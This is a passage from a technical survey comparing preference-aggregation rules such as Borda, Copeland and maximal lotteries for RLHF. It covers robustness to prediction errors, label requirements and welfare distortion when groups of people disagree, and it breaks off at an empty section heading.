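People who match on every recorded demographic trait can still disagree sharply, as Halpern and colleagues note in their paper on calibrated ensembles, so grouping people by demographics doesn't reliably separate different preferences. Their method avoids boundaries between groups, but the developer still has to decide which reward functions in the ensemble are too extreme to keep. They prove that removing outliers can harm calibration only to a limited extent, but the guarantee is weak for divided populations. If even the best single reward function disagrees with a random person a third of the time, the guaranteed accuracy is no better than predicting 50–50 for every pair.

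Some questions also need one answer, such as whether a company's chatbot should help with a dangerous request. Randomly mixing help and refusals is a bad way to handle such requests. If a tenth of labellers want the model to comply, and it complies 10% of the time, a user who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of getting help at least once. Halpern and colleagues accept that on highly contested issues, a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than an answer that mirrors the population. The objection is weaker against multi-party RLHF, because a suitable welfare rule can select a single response.

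Giving each group its own answers may also narrow what people see. If grieving users in group 1 get only secular replies, and those in group 2 get only replies that mention faith, neither group encounters the other's way of thinking. The survey by Halpern and colleagues reports calls to limit personalisation for this reason, and the paper on calibrated ensembles gives the same concern as one reason to keep ensembles small. Showing users both replies would avoid the problem but make answers longer.

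Personalisation also depends on guessing a user's group correctly. If group 1 gets a utility of 0.9 from A, giving everyone A yields an average of 0.94. Giving each user the favourite of their apparent group beats that only if the guess is right more than 87% of the time. If group 1 gets just 0.2 from A, the best single answer is B, with an average of 0.6, and guessing correctly 55% of the time is enough. Personalisation is therefore easiest to justify when no single answer suits both groups well.

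## When the two rules agree, and which withstands prediction errors better

Borda and Copeland disagree in the running example because the population contains two groups with different priorities. If everyone's rankings varied around a single central ranking, both rules would recover the same order given enough data. The rules also react differently when a system mispredicts some of people's preferences, and researchers have argued on statistical grounds that Borda withstands these errors better.

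### One population, one order

Under the Plackett-Luce model, win rates follow the Bradley-Terry formula, so a response wins a majority against every response with a lower score. Copeland therefore ranks responses by score. Borda does too, because a higher-scoring response has a higher win rate against any third response.

In the Mallows model, each disagreement with the central ranking multiplies a ranking's probability by a constant factor φ, between 0 and 1. Procaccia, Singh and de Raaij (2026), in *The Epistemic Approach to Voting*, describe an equivalent process in which a person judges every pair separately, gets each one right with probability 1/(1 + φ), and starts again if the answers form a cycle.

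Suppose the central ranking places y above z. Swapping y and z in any other ranking that has y above z, or in the central ranking itself, adds at least one disagreement with the central ranking, so the new ranking is less likely. All possible rankings pair off this way, and the likelier ranking in each pair has y above z. So y beats z by majority and has the higher Borda score. The same pairing shows that y does at least as well as z against any third response, so Copeland also ranks y above z.

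Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2018), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, call this condition *swap-dominance*. Option y swap-dominates option z if every ranking with y above z is at least as common as the same ranking with y and z exchanged. They prove that an option that swap-dominates all the others wins or ties for first place under any rule that treats all people and all options alike and never penalises an option for rising in someone's ranking. Borda, Copeland and counting first places are all such rules. Under Plackett-Luce, the option with the highest score always swap-dominates the rest. Removing losing options then never changes the Borda or Copeland winner, whereas removing C does in the running example.

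The running example fails the condition. Forty per cent of people rank the replies A, C, B and nobody ranks them B, C, A, so B does not swap-dominate A. Sixty per cent rank them B, A, C and nobody ranks them A, B, C, so A does not swap-dominate B either. But A swap-dominates C, and both rules rank A above C. Each group satisfies the condition on its own, with B on top in group 1 and A on top in group 2, and the rules disagree only when the groups are mixed.

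When all the rankings come from one population, the choice of rule matters little. In *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules*, Boehmer, Bredereck and Peters (2022) found that ranking by Borda score produced similar rankings to Baldwin's method, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the lowest Borda score and always puts a Condorcet winner first. They compared the two on 10,000 sets of rankings at each noise level, with each set containing 100 Mallows rankings of ten options.

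If anything, the theory for a single population favours majority rules. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, ask how many Mallows rankings of m options a rule needs to recover the full central order with probability 1 − ε. For every rule that satisfies pairwise majority consistency, the number grows only in proportion to ln(m/ε), and no rule can do better. Their bound for Borda has an extra factor of m², but it is only an upper bound, so Borda may need fewer rankings than it suggests.

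### Virtual democracy

Some automated systems make too many decisions for people to vote on each one. *Virtual democracy* replaces the voters with models of them. Each person compares some example options, a model learns to predict that person's rankings, and a voting rule combines the predictions for each new decision.

Noothigattu and colleagues built a very large version from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. They had 18.3 million comparisons from 1.3 million people, or about 14 each. A list of 23 features, such as the number of pregnant women or whether pedestrians were crossing legally, describes each outcome x. Person i has a list of weights w_i, and the model assumes that they choose x over z with probability

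Φ(w_i · (x − z)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

A car can't run 1.3 million models in an emergency, so the researchers averaged all the weights into a single model. This model describes one population with one centre, so swap-dominance holds, and Borda and Copeland both choose the outcome with the highest average score. In 3,000 test cases, the researchers compared this choice with the Borda winner from rankings sampled from the individual models. The two matched 98.2% of the time with two outcomes and 95.1% with ten.

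The rules agree here because averaging has already removed the differences between the groups. If a developer averaged the two groups' utilities in the running example, either A or B would come first, and every reasonable rule would then choose that option. The test also used Borda as its benchmark, so we can't tell from it how often Copeland would have chosen differently on the individual models. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that a mixture of several models might summarise the population better, but point out that their theory would no longer apply.

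A smaller system can keep everyone's model separate. The 2019 project *WeBuildAI* developed such a system with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that decides which organisation receives each food donation. The 23 voters were donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many answered about 100 comparisons, and their models then predicted roughly 90% of comparisons correctly. For each donation, the system predicted how every voter would rank hundreds of organisations and combined the rankings by weighted Borda count. The participants chose how much weight each of the four groups received. They felt confident that the models represented their beliefs.

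Borda was also easy to explain. The screen showed an organisation's average position in each group's predicted rankings, and a user could work out its Borda score from those four numbers and the weights.

### Why Borda withstands errors

The food-rescue system raised the question of which voting rule would give the same result on predicted preferences as on people's real ones. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, assume that each person has their own true ranking and that the predicted ranking is a Mallows draw around it. People can therefore disagree in this model, and φ measures only prediction error.

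A developer can't observe φ directly, only the share of comparisons that the models predict correctly. The value of φ implied by this share depends on how far apart the compared options are in a person's ranking. If the 90% accuracy refers to neighbouring options, φ is 0.11. If it refers to someone's first and tenth choices, φ is about 0.71, and the models order neighbours correctly only 58% of the time. Kahng and colleagues write κ for the position of the option compared with the first choice, so κ is 2 in the first case and 10 in the second.

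Their theorem for Borda requires that accuracy on such pairs exceed one half and that the average Borda scores of the two options, in points per voter, differ by at least a constant times κ log κ. Borda then puts the two options in the same order on the predictions as on the true rankings with probability at least 1 − εⁿ for n voters. Any positive ε is possible, but a smaller ε requires a larger constant.

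The proof relies on large errors being rare. The chance that a prediction moves an option s or more places in a given direction is at most φ^s/(1 − φ). The errors across all n voters must add up to ns places to shift the option's average position by s places. For large enough s, the probability of this shrinks exponentially as n grows. If two options are 2s places apart on average, their order can change only if at least one of them shifts by s or more places.

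The guarantee is weak for the short lists of responses used in RLHF. At φ = 0.5, the bound in the proof starts to help only when two options are about 13 places apart on average, which is impossible with nine responses. Borda does better in practice than this bound suggests. With three options, prediction errors shrink every expected gap between Borda scores by the same factor, so with enough voters the errors never change the order. With four or more options, the errors can reverse small gaps.

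Kahng and colleagues also ran simulations with 100 voters and 40 options. When all the true rankings came from one Mallows population, Borda never reversed a pair at φ = 0.3 or below. For the pairs with the closest scores, the error rate was about 0.7% at φ = 0.4, about 10% at φ = 0.5 and nearly half at φ = 0.9. Error rates fell quickly as the gap in scores widened. When the true rankings came equally from two populations with opposite centres, the error rate for the closest pairs was around 40% at φ = 0.4.

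The simulations tested only Borda, so they don't show that it beats the alternatives. The large number of options also made the task easier. Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy (2024), in *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives*, warn that the same φ means relatively less noise as options are added. By the formula they use, a ranking drawn at φ = 0.5 gets 27% of pairs wrong on average with four options, but only 5% with 40.

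### How errors can overturn a majority

Kahng and colleagues also prove that no rule satisfying pairwise majority consistency is robust in this way. With three or more options and any φ between 0 and 1, some true rankings have no cycle and no close ties, yet with enough voters the predicted majorities almost certainly form a different order. Copeland and Kemeny's rule both follow the predicted majorities, so their results change too.

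In the proof, a majority ranks one option first and the others in a fixed order below it, while the minority uses the same order but puts that option last. With three options, this is the running example, apart from the size of the majority. Adding Mallows errors to everyone's ranking gives these results for a large population:

| φ | Neighbours predicted in the right order | Predicted share preferring B to A | Copeland's choice | Borda's choice |
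|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 60.0% | B | A |
| 0.18 | 85% | 52.8% | B | A |
| 0.5 | 67% | 49.5% | A | A |

The errors affect the two groups differently, so they don't cancel out. Group 1 places B directly above A, and at φ = 0.5 the models reverse the two for 33% of its members. Group 2 places C between A and B, and the models reverse A and B for only 24% of its members. B therefore loses the support of 20% of the population and gains the support of only 9.5%.

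Errors can overturn larger majorities when there are more options. With ten options and φ = 0.5, an option that 70% of people rank first appears to lose to the next one by 53 to 47. Adding voters makes the wrong result more certain, because the predictions are biased and not just noisy.

This is a real weakness of majority rules, but the table also shows that a rule can be robust to prediction errors and still reject the option most people prefer. Borda ranks A first on both the true rankings and the predictions. In the ten-option case, it rejects the option that 70% of people rank first, with or without prediction errors. If B should win because 60% of people prefer it, Copeland is right in two of the three rows and Borda in none. The theorems are a good reason to use Borda if one already accepts its answer on error-free data, but a much weaker reason to prefer that answer in the first place.

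Consistency alone can't settle the choice, since a rule that ignored the votes and always returned the same order would be consistent. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (Berker, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) excludes such rules by considering only those that treat all options and all voters alike. It then splits the voters at random into two halves, applies each rule to both, and chooses the rule whose two results agree best. A developer could use this test on real preference data without assuming a Mallows model, but it would miss the problem in the table because both halves would contain the same bias.

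### From predicted rankings to direct labels

Ordinary RLHF starts with people's own answers, so some of these errors don't arise. If every labeller slips with the same probability e on every pair, a win rate of p becomes

e + (1 − 2e)p.

At an error rate of 10%, for example, a 60% majority becomes 58%. As long as the error rate e is below one half, no majority reverses and the Borda order stays the same.

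Labels resemble the predicted rankings if people choose wrongly more often when their preference is mild. Suppose group 1 makes up 60% of people and slightly prefers B to A, so its members choose B only 70% of the time. Group 2, the other 40%, strongly prefers A and chooses it 95% of the time. B's observed win rate is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 44%, although most people prefer it. Collecting more labels would not correct this, because the win rate would settle at 44%. Whether this is an error depends on whether strong preferences should count for more than mild ones.

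*Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (2021) proves that if some votes are arbitrary or corrupted and each voter compares only a few options, every method's error grows with the number of options. This limit does not apply when voters rank all the options.

### How many labels a close contest needs

Even with no bias, a developer needs enough labels to tell which side has the majority. Suppose a different random person provides each label for a pair, and the true win rate exceeds one half by d. The margin of error at 95% confidence is about 1.96 × 0.5/√n for n labels, and it is as small as d when

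n = 0.96/d².

If the true win rate is 52.85%, about what remains of B's majority in the second row of the table, d is 0.0285 and n is roughly 1,200. With that many labels, the developer has only about an even chance of observing a win rate that clearly differs from 50%. Raising that chance to 80% takes about twice as many labels.

| True win rate | Labels until the margin of error equals the lead | Labels for an 80% chance of detecting the majority |
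|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 190 |
| 55% | 380 | 780 |
| 52.85% | **1,200** | 2,400 |
| 51% | 9,600 | 19,600 |

These numbers are for a single pair of responses to a single prompt, whereas a typical dataset has one label per pair. A developer could pool labels from similar prompts, but only by assuming that people's preferences are the same across those prompts.

Borda doesn't always need fewer labels than Copeland. In the running example, the margin of error equals B's lead over A with about 92 labels on that pair. Establishing that A has a higher Borda score than B takes about 115 labels on each of the three pairs, because the difference between the two scores combines the errors from all three contests. Borda needs fewer labels when two responses have very different average win rates but nearly tie in their direct contest, while Copeland needs fewer when the majorities are clear but the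 Borda scores are close.

### The reply for Copeland

Copeland's defenders can reply that errors matter only in near-tied contests. If 51% prefer y to z, choosing z by mistake goes against a very small majority. Larger majorities are less likely to be reversed. In the model used by Kahng and colleagues, the predictions preserve a person's preference between two options with probability at least 1/(1 + φ). Given enough voters, they therefore preserve any true majority larger than (1 + φ)/2. At φ = 0.11, where the models order neighbouring options correctly 90% of the time, this covers every majority above 56%.

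The reply is convincing when predictions are that accurate. At φ = 0.5, however, the threshold rises to 75%, and few people would call a 70–30 contest a near-tie. A single close contest can also decide the winner under Copeland. *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners* (2022) constructs an election in which a candidate with a majority of first places loses under Copeland once some voters swap that candidate with their second choice, even if no other contest changes.

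A developer can reduce the cost of close contests by choosing which pairs to compare as the answers come in. Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, study how many comparisons this takes if a Condorcet winner exists. The direct method compares the winner with each of its rivals. To be wrong with probability at most δ, it needs a number of comparisons roughly proportional to

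log(1/δ) · Σ 1/d_z², summed over all rivals z,

where d_z is the winner's lead over z, measured as its win rate minus one half. One rival that trails by a single percentage point then adds 10,000 to the sum, while a rival that loses 60–40 adds only 100.

Their algorithm can avoid the narrow contests. A response that loses to anything can't be the Condorcet winner, so a clear defeat by some third response is enough to rule it out. In the running example, B leads both A and C by 0.1, so the direct sum is 200. But A beats C unanimously, and using that lead of 0.5 to rule out C would add 4 instead of 100, reducing the sum to 104. Finding such clear defeats also takes comparisons, and can take many when there are many responses. Saad and colleagues prove that the total number of comparisons is within logarithmic factors of the minimum possible.

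The algorithm needs fewer comparisons only in some populations. When the population follows a single Bradley-Terry model, the winner is also every rival's strongest opponent, so no third response can rule a rival out in fewer comparisons. Mixed groups can produce the lopsided contests that the algorithm exploits, but they can also produce cycles. If the preferences have no Condorcet winner, every response loses to some other response, so we learn nothing about the last remaining response by ruling out the others.

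## How much welfare each rule can lose under a mixture of groups

With unlimited labels, a developer would know every win rate exactly but might still not know which response gives people the highest average utility. Borda and Copeland can each pick a response with far lower average utility than the best one. Which rule does this depends on how strong each group's preferences are, and win rates only partly reflect that strength.

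### Two populations with the same rankings

In the running example, group 1 ranks the three replies B, A, C and group 2 ranks them A, C, B. Many different utilities fit these rankings. In the first population below, nearly everyone is happy with A. In the second, group 1 badly wants B, and group 2 doesn't care much about any of the replies.

| Population | Group 1 (60%) | Group 2 (40%) | Average for A | Average for B | Average for C |
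|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | B 1, A 0.9, C 0 | A 1, C 0.5, B 0 | **0.94** | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Second | B 1, A 0.1, C 0 | A 0.2, C 0.1, B 0 | 0.14 | **0.60** | 0.04 |

Suppose people choose with a sharpness of β = 20. Someone with a utility gap of 0.1 between two replies then picks the better one 88% of the time, and someone with a gap of 0.5 almost always does. At β = 5, the same gaps give 62% and 92%. Combining the two groups in proportion to their sizes produces these results:

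| Population | β | B against A | B against C | A against C | Borda scores of A and B | Borda picks | Copeland picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 52.8% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 1.47, 1.13 | **A** | B |
| Second | 20 | 60.7% | 64.8% | 88.1% | 1.27, 1.25 | A | **B** |
| First | 5 | 37.6% | 62.6% | 96.3% | 1.59, 1.00 | **A** | **A** |
| Second | 5 | 70.1% | 74.7% | 62.2% | 0.92, 1.45 | **B** | **B** |

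The picks in bold have the highest average utility. At β = 20, Borda picks A in both populations, while Copeland and the maximal lottery pick B in both. Copeland and the maximal lottery lose more than a third of the attainable average utility in the first population, and Borda loses more than three quarters in the second.

At β = 5, both rules pick the best reply in both populations, because when choices are noisy, how often people choose a reply depends on how strongly they prefer it. In the first population, members of group 1 barely prefer B to A, so they often choose A, and B loses its majority. Copeland switches to A once β falls below about 16. In the second population, Borda switches to B once β falls below about 19.

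*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) offers a way to judge whether a value of β is realistic. If someone picks the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6. At β = 20, they would make that mistake about once in 485 million comparisons. By this standard, both rules would choose well in both populations. But real choices may not follow the logistic curve. A labeller who slightly prefers short replies and applies that preference every time behaves as if β were very large when the gap between responses is small.

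### Win rates that fit two opposite answers

The two populations have somewhat different win rates at β = 20, so a cleverer rule might treat them differently. Other pairs of populations have identical win rates. Suppose 31.6% of people get a utility of 1 from response y and 0 from z, while the other 68.4% get 0.05 from z and 0 from y. At β = 20, the first group almost always chooses y, and the second chooses z 73% of the time. The responses tie, although y's average utility is 0.316 and z's is only 0.034. Swapping the two responses would produce the same data, so a developer can't tell from the tie which one has about nine times the average utility of the other.

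Halpern and colleagues trace the problem to the logistic curve that links utility gaps to choices, which flattens as the gap grows. At β = 20, widening a gap from 0 to 0.05 adds 23 percentage points to the chance of choosing the better response, while widening it from 0.05 to 1 adds only 27. Many mild preferences can therefore offset a few strong ones. If the curve were a straight line, equal increases in the gap would raise the win rate equally, so the win rate would reveal the average gap. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already proved that comparisons can't always reveal the order of average utilities, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* extends this result to anonymous data under any continuous model of choice.

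### What standard training maximises instead

The same paper also analyzes DPO, a training method that skips the reward model. With enough of the same kind of data, the higher a response's Borda score, the more DPO raises its probability relative to the starting model. Switching from ordinary RLHF to DPO therefore doesn't change the voting rule.

The paper illustrates the welfare loss with summaries of different lengths. A third of people value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third value them at 0, 1 and 4, and the last third value a medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries both average 1.33, and medium ones average 1. But with β = 1, a medium summary wins 50.3% of comparisons against each of the others, so it has the highest Borda score. It is also a Condorcet winner, so Copeland and the lottery would also choose it, despite its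 lower average value.

Another example uses a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The researchers estimated how much three political groups valued each of the four answers. Borda favoured the third answer, which was no group's first choice, while average utility favoured the fourth, "not at all likely". This is a strange test because respondents were describing themselves, not choosing an answer for everyone. In 306 of 1,519 such questions, the Borda order could change when the researchers varied how often each answer appeared as an opponent.

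If the groups are equally large, a developer can rank the alternatives by average utility by having a member of every group label each pair and keeping only the unanimous labels. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a group's odds of choosing y over z are e^(βd), where d is the group's utility gap between them. The odds that a unanimous label favors y are the product of the groups' odds, which depends only on the sum of their gaps.

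Suppose that at β = 5 one group gains 1 from having y instead of z and another loses 0.5. Both choose y 7.5% of the time and both choose z 0.6% of the time. The ratio is about 12, or e^2.5, which correctly indicates a net gain of 0.5. But the method discards the labels for the other 92% of pairs, on which the groups disagree. The paper proves that with more than three groups, any loss function of this kind that trains the language model directly and converges on the right policy must do the same.

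The loss from pooling was modest in an experiment with the language model Llama-3-8B. The researchers relabelled a public set of chatbot comparisons as if three groups favoured long, short and medium-length text. An ordinary reward model trained on the pooled labels matched the average utility on 89.6% of test pairs, compared with 93.9% for one trained on unanimous labels. For DPO, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%.

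### Limits on the loss

The ratio of the best available average utility to the average utility of the rule's choice is 0.94/0.60 = 1.6 for Copeland in the first population at β = 20, and 0.60/0.14 = 4.3 for Borda in the second. A rule's distortion is the highest value of this ratio across all populations.

Without noise, the ratio has no upper limit. If A is worth 0.01 to group 1 and 0.02 to group 2, and C is worth 0 to group 1 and 0.01 to group 2, the rankings in the second population stay the same and Borda still picks A, but the ratio rises to 43. Dividing group 1's utilities in the first population by 100 has a similar effect on Copeland. Earlier theorists tried to limit the ratio by assuming that each person's utilities add up to 1. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* recounts that Borda and Copeland still have unlimited distortion under that assumption. The best deterministic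 rule by this measure is plurality, which counts only first places, though few voting theorists recommend it.

Gölz and colleagues, and then *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, add noise to the votes instead. Each person has their own utilities between 0 and 1, and the population can be any mixture of people. Each person compares pairs by their own Bradley-Terry model, or ranks all the responses by their own Plackett-Luce model, where a response of utility u has a score of βu. Everyone shares one β, but the population as a whole needn't follow either model.

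The limits for a very large number of voters and m responses depend on one quantity,

R = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is just over β/2 when β is large.

| Rule | Distortion is at most | Distortion can reach | Upper limit for β = 4.6 and m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | R | R, with many responses | **2.3** |
| Borda | 2R | nearly β, for large β | 4.7 |
| Copeland | 2R | nearly β, for large β | 4.7 |
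| Plurality | the smaller of e^(2β)/β and 1 + m·e^β/(2 + ln(m − 1)) | about half the smaller of e^β and m, minus 1 | 237 |
| Random dictatorship | m·e^β | nearly m − 1, for large β | 990 |

The results for the lottery and the lower limit for Borda come from Gölz and colleagues, and the rest come from the later paper. Gölz and colleagues also prove that if each person answers only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below R for every number of responses. The lottery therefore has the best possible guarantee. Their proof extends the tie between y and z to many responses. One response is far better than the rest, but every contest is a tie, so no rule can do better than choosing at random.

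Gölz and colleagues had already proved an upper limit of R² for Borda. The newer limit of 2R is lower only when β is above about 3.8, so the older one remains more useful when choices are very noisy. At β = 2, for example, R² is 1.7 and 2R is 2.6.

Plurality does badly because similar responses split the vote. Suppose 88% of people get a utility of 1 from each of nine responses and 0 from a tenth, while the other 12% get 1 from the tenth and 0 from the rest. At β = 4.6, the tenth response gets about 11% of first places and each of the others gets just under 10%. Plurality therefore picks the tenth response, which has an average utility of 0.12, over responses that average 0.88.

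Random dictatorship gives each response a probability equal to its share of first places, so it rarely picks a compromise that few people rank first. For example, nine equal groups might each have a favourite worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, while a tenth response is worth 0.9 to everybody. If choices are nearly noiseless, the rule almost always produces some group's favourite, for an average welfare of 0.11 instead of 0.9. This is a serious drawback of matching the model's answers to group sizes.

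### Why noise makes the limits finite

A person who barely prefers y still casts a full vote for it when there is no noise. With noise, such a slight preference adds almost nothing to y's win rate, so y can't win a majority unless it gives people some real utility.

Gölz and colleagues make this precise with two straight lines. The logistic curve is never steeper than β/4, so someone who prefers y to z by a gap d chooses y with probability at most 1/2 + (β/4)d. The curve also flattens as gaps widen, so its average slope is lowest over the widest possible gap, from 0 to 1. Someone who prefers z by d therefore chooses y with probability at most 1/2 − (σ(β) − 1/2)d. Write U for average utility. Averaging over everyone gives

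P(y ≻ z) − 1/2 ≤ (β/4) · U(y) − (σ(β) − 1/2) · U(z).

If y wins or ties, the left side is at least zero, so U(z) is at most R times U(y), because R is the ratio of the two slopes. Choosing y over z therefore reduces welfare by at most a factor of R. The maximal lottery wins at least half the time on average against any response, including the best one, so the same inequality limits its loss.

Bounding Copeland's loss may require two pairwise contests. Suppose Copeland picks Z although X has the highest average utility. If Z beats or ties X, the loss is at most R. If X beats Z, then Z must beat or tie some Y that beats or ties X, since otherwise X would have the higher Copeland score. Because Z beats or ties Y, U(Y) ≤ R · U(Z).

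The other step uses a hypothetical response that is worth nothing to anyone. Z gets at least half the votes against Y, and Z's utility can account for at most (β/4) · U(Z) of that share, so the worthless response would get at least 1/2 − (β/4) · U(Z) against Y. X's share against Y should exceed the worthless response's share by at least (σ(β) − 1/2) · (U(X) − U(Y)), but X gets at most half the votes, so U(X) − U(Y) ≤ R · U(Z). Adding the two results gives U(X) ≤ 2R · U(Z).

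The proof for Borda is almost the same, but it uses the average of all the other responses in place of Y. So the two rules have the same upper limit, even though only Borda counts margins.

### What Copeland loses by ignoring margins

Copeland comes close to its limit when two narrow contests count as much as a landslide. Consider this population at β = 20:

| Share of people | Utility of X | Utility of Y | Utility of Z |
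|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| 29% | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Average | **0.54** | 0.31 | 0.03 |

Z beats Y with 50.4% of the vote, Y beats X with 50.4%, and X beats Z with 70.8%. Each response has one win, so Copeland ties all three. If the tie-break picks Z, average utility is about a sixteenth of what X would give. Borda picks X, because its large win over Z far outweighs its narrow loss to Y. The maximal lottery picks Y 96% of the time and gives an average utility of 0.31.

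Copeland picks Z even without an unlucky tie-break if the list contains a second, identical copy of Y. Z then has two wins, while X has one and each copy of Y has one and a half. Borda can also pick Z, but only if the list is much more lopsided. With 50 copies of Y, almost all of a response's Borda score comes from its contests with Y, and Z narrowly comes first. Gölz and colleagues use the same weakness to prove their lower limit for Borda, with nearly all comparisons involving one response.

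Breaking ties by margin would help in this example, but it can't match the lottery in general. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* considers deterministic rules that use each margin only to some fixed precision, such as the nearest percentage point. For large β, every such rule has distortion of at least about 5β/8, compared with the lottery's β/2. The lowest distortion achievable by deterministic rules that use exact margins is not yet known.

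### When disagreement is a matter of distance

Copeland does clearly better than Borda in a separate line of research that represents people and options as points in a space. The farther an option is from a person, the worse it suits them. A rule's *metric distortion* is the worst-case ratio between people's total distance to the option it chooses and their total distance to the best option.

Representing preferences as distances limits how strongly a minority can feel, so majorities are more trustworthy. Suppose most people are closer to option W than to option V, and D is the distance between the two. Each person in the majority is at least D/2 from V, so the average distance to V is at least D/4. Choosing W instead of V makes nobody in the majority worse off and adds at most D to each other person's distance, which raises the average by at most D/2. The average distance to W is then at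 most three times that to V, even without noise.

Borda has no such protection, because it can overrule a large majority. Suppose there are ten options and just under 90% of people are exactly at V, with W as their second choice. The rest are halfway between V and W and rank W first and V last. Borda picks W, and the total distance is about 19 times what it would be with V.

*Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Goyal and Sarmasarkar, 2024) adds noise to this model. A person at distances d_y and d_z from options y and z chooses y with probability 1/(1 + (d_y/d_z)^θ), where θ plays the role of β.

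| Rule | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland | **5** | at most about 2 when θ = 2, and limited for any number of options |
| Borda | 2m − 1 | limited when θ is 2 or less, otherwise grows like m^(1 − 2/θ) |
| Random dictatorship | 3 | at least 1 + (m − 1)^(1/θ)/2 |

Noise helps Borda because people halfway between V and W no longer always choose W. But when θ = 4, Borda's distortion still grows like the square root of the number of options. Random dictatorship looks better than Copeland without noise, but with noise it gets worse as options are added.

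Whether these results apply to chatbots depends on whether preferences behave like distances. Gölz and colleagues point out that under the distance model, if two people both like one response and one of them also likes a second, the other must like the second as well. Suppose a utility of 1 means a distance of 0, and a utility of 0 means a distance of 1. The first population at the start of this section, where Borda did better, is then impossible, because both groups like A and group 1 also likes B, but group 2 gets nothing from B. The second population, where Copeland did better, is still possible. The distance model may suit questions on a political spectrum, but it poorly describes two groups who share one taste and differ sharply on another.

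### When the model must stay near its starting point

All these limits assume that training can move the language model to any response. In practice, RLHF keeps the model close to where it started, and Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion can then grow exponentially with β.

A version of their example uses three responses, D, E and F, at β = 10. One person in 5,000 gets a utility of 1 from E and nothing from the others. Everyone else gets 1 from F, 0.1 from D and nothing from E. On average, F is by far the best response, and D is 500 times as good as E. Suppose the starting model produces D and E equally often and almost never F, so that training can shift its output freely between D and E but can't make F common.

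In a direct contest, D beats E by 73 to 27. But suppose nearly all the comparisons in the data are against F. Both D and E almost always lose to F, but E loses slightly less often because of its few devoted supporters. The reward model therefore scores E above D, and training moves the language model towards E. If training could move the model all the way to F, the mistake wouldn't matter, because F has the highest reward.

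Nash learning from human feedback avoids this problem because its opponent is under the same limit on movement. It compares responses that the model can produce, and its distortion is at most R for any starting model and any choice of comparisons. The distortion of ordinary RLHF can be unbounded if the two responses in a comparison can depend on each other.

The bad case occurs only when the data and the starting model are severely mismatched. In the example, F has to appear in comparisons more than 20,000 times as often as D or E, although the model almost never produces it. Developers often compare responses sampled from the model itself. Gölz and colleagues know that the distortion can be close to β in that case, but whether it can be much worse is an open question.

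### Typical losses

*Beyond the worst case* (2023) objects that distortion measures a rule by its most damaging profile, however rare that profile is, and so may not explain why some rules work well in practice.

When choices are noiseless, neither Borda nor Copeland has any limit on its distortion, but one can still do better than the other in typical cases. If each group in the running example has three random utilities between 0 and 1, assigned in the order of its ranking, A has a higher average than B in about 66% of cases. Borda is therefore right about twice as often as Copeland on these rankings.

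Borda does well here because the largest, middle and smallest of three such numbers average 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which are evenly spaced, like Borda's points. In a large population whose utilities are drawn this way, Borda picks the response with the highest average utility. If most responses were nearly worthless and a few were excellent, first places should get extra weight.

*Optimal Voting* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments on Euclidean preferences, where people favour options near them in ordinary space, Borda typically gave much higher average utility than other rules. The worst-case limits for such preferences favour Copeland. The lottery's advantage may also disappear outside the worst case. *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation* (2023), which studies expected losses, finds that deterministic rules are as powerful as randomised ones in its setting.

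The ratio is a questionable measure of harm. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* notes that people in the model choose by differences in utility, while distortion compares ratios. If we halve every utility in the second population, then add 0.5 to each and double β to 40, every choice probability stays the same. But the ratio for Borda falls from 4.3 to 0.80/0.57 = 1.4, while the guaranteed limit doubles from 20 to 40.

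Measured losses are much smaller than the theoretical limits. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as utilities and simulated one noiseless comparison per person, a case where the theoretical limit is infinite. For each of six overlapping groups, they divided the utility of the best fixed lottery for that group by the utility the group received, keeping all lotteries fairly close to an even mix of the coffees. For the worst-off group, this ratio was 1.28 under Nash learning and 1.12 when everyone got the even mix. Training on the whole population's preferences therefore raised the overall average but left some groups worse off than no training.

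In a second experiment, a language model played people with different backgrounds and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" For the worst-off group, Nash learning reached 1.36 and the even mix reached 1.74, partly because two of the answers were wrong. Neither experiment tested Borda or Copeland.

Brodkey and colleagues propose a method that lowers the worst-group figures to 1.08 and 1.07. It learns a lottery for each group and gives someone who belongs to several groups a weighted mixture of those groups' lotteries. With enough data, every listed group gets the same guarantee of R that Nash learning gives the population as a whole. The guarantee approaches 1 for a group whose members share a favourite response, as long as training can reach it. The developer must know each user's groups during both training and use, but needs only one comparison per person.

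## Whether the guarantees survive a reward model that must generalise

The theorems so far assume that the developer can give every response its own score. A real reward model can't do this, because it also has to score responses that nobody has compared. It computes every score from the same parameters, so raising one response's score changes others too, and there are some rankings it can't produce. Borda and Copeland both satisfy Pareto optimality when any ranking is possible, but Ge and colleagues prove that both can violate it when the model can produce only some rankings.

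### Rankings out of reach

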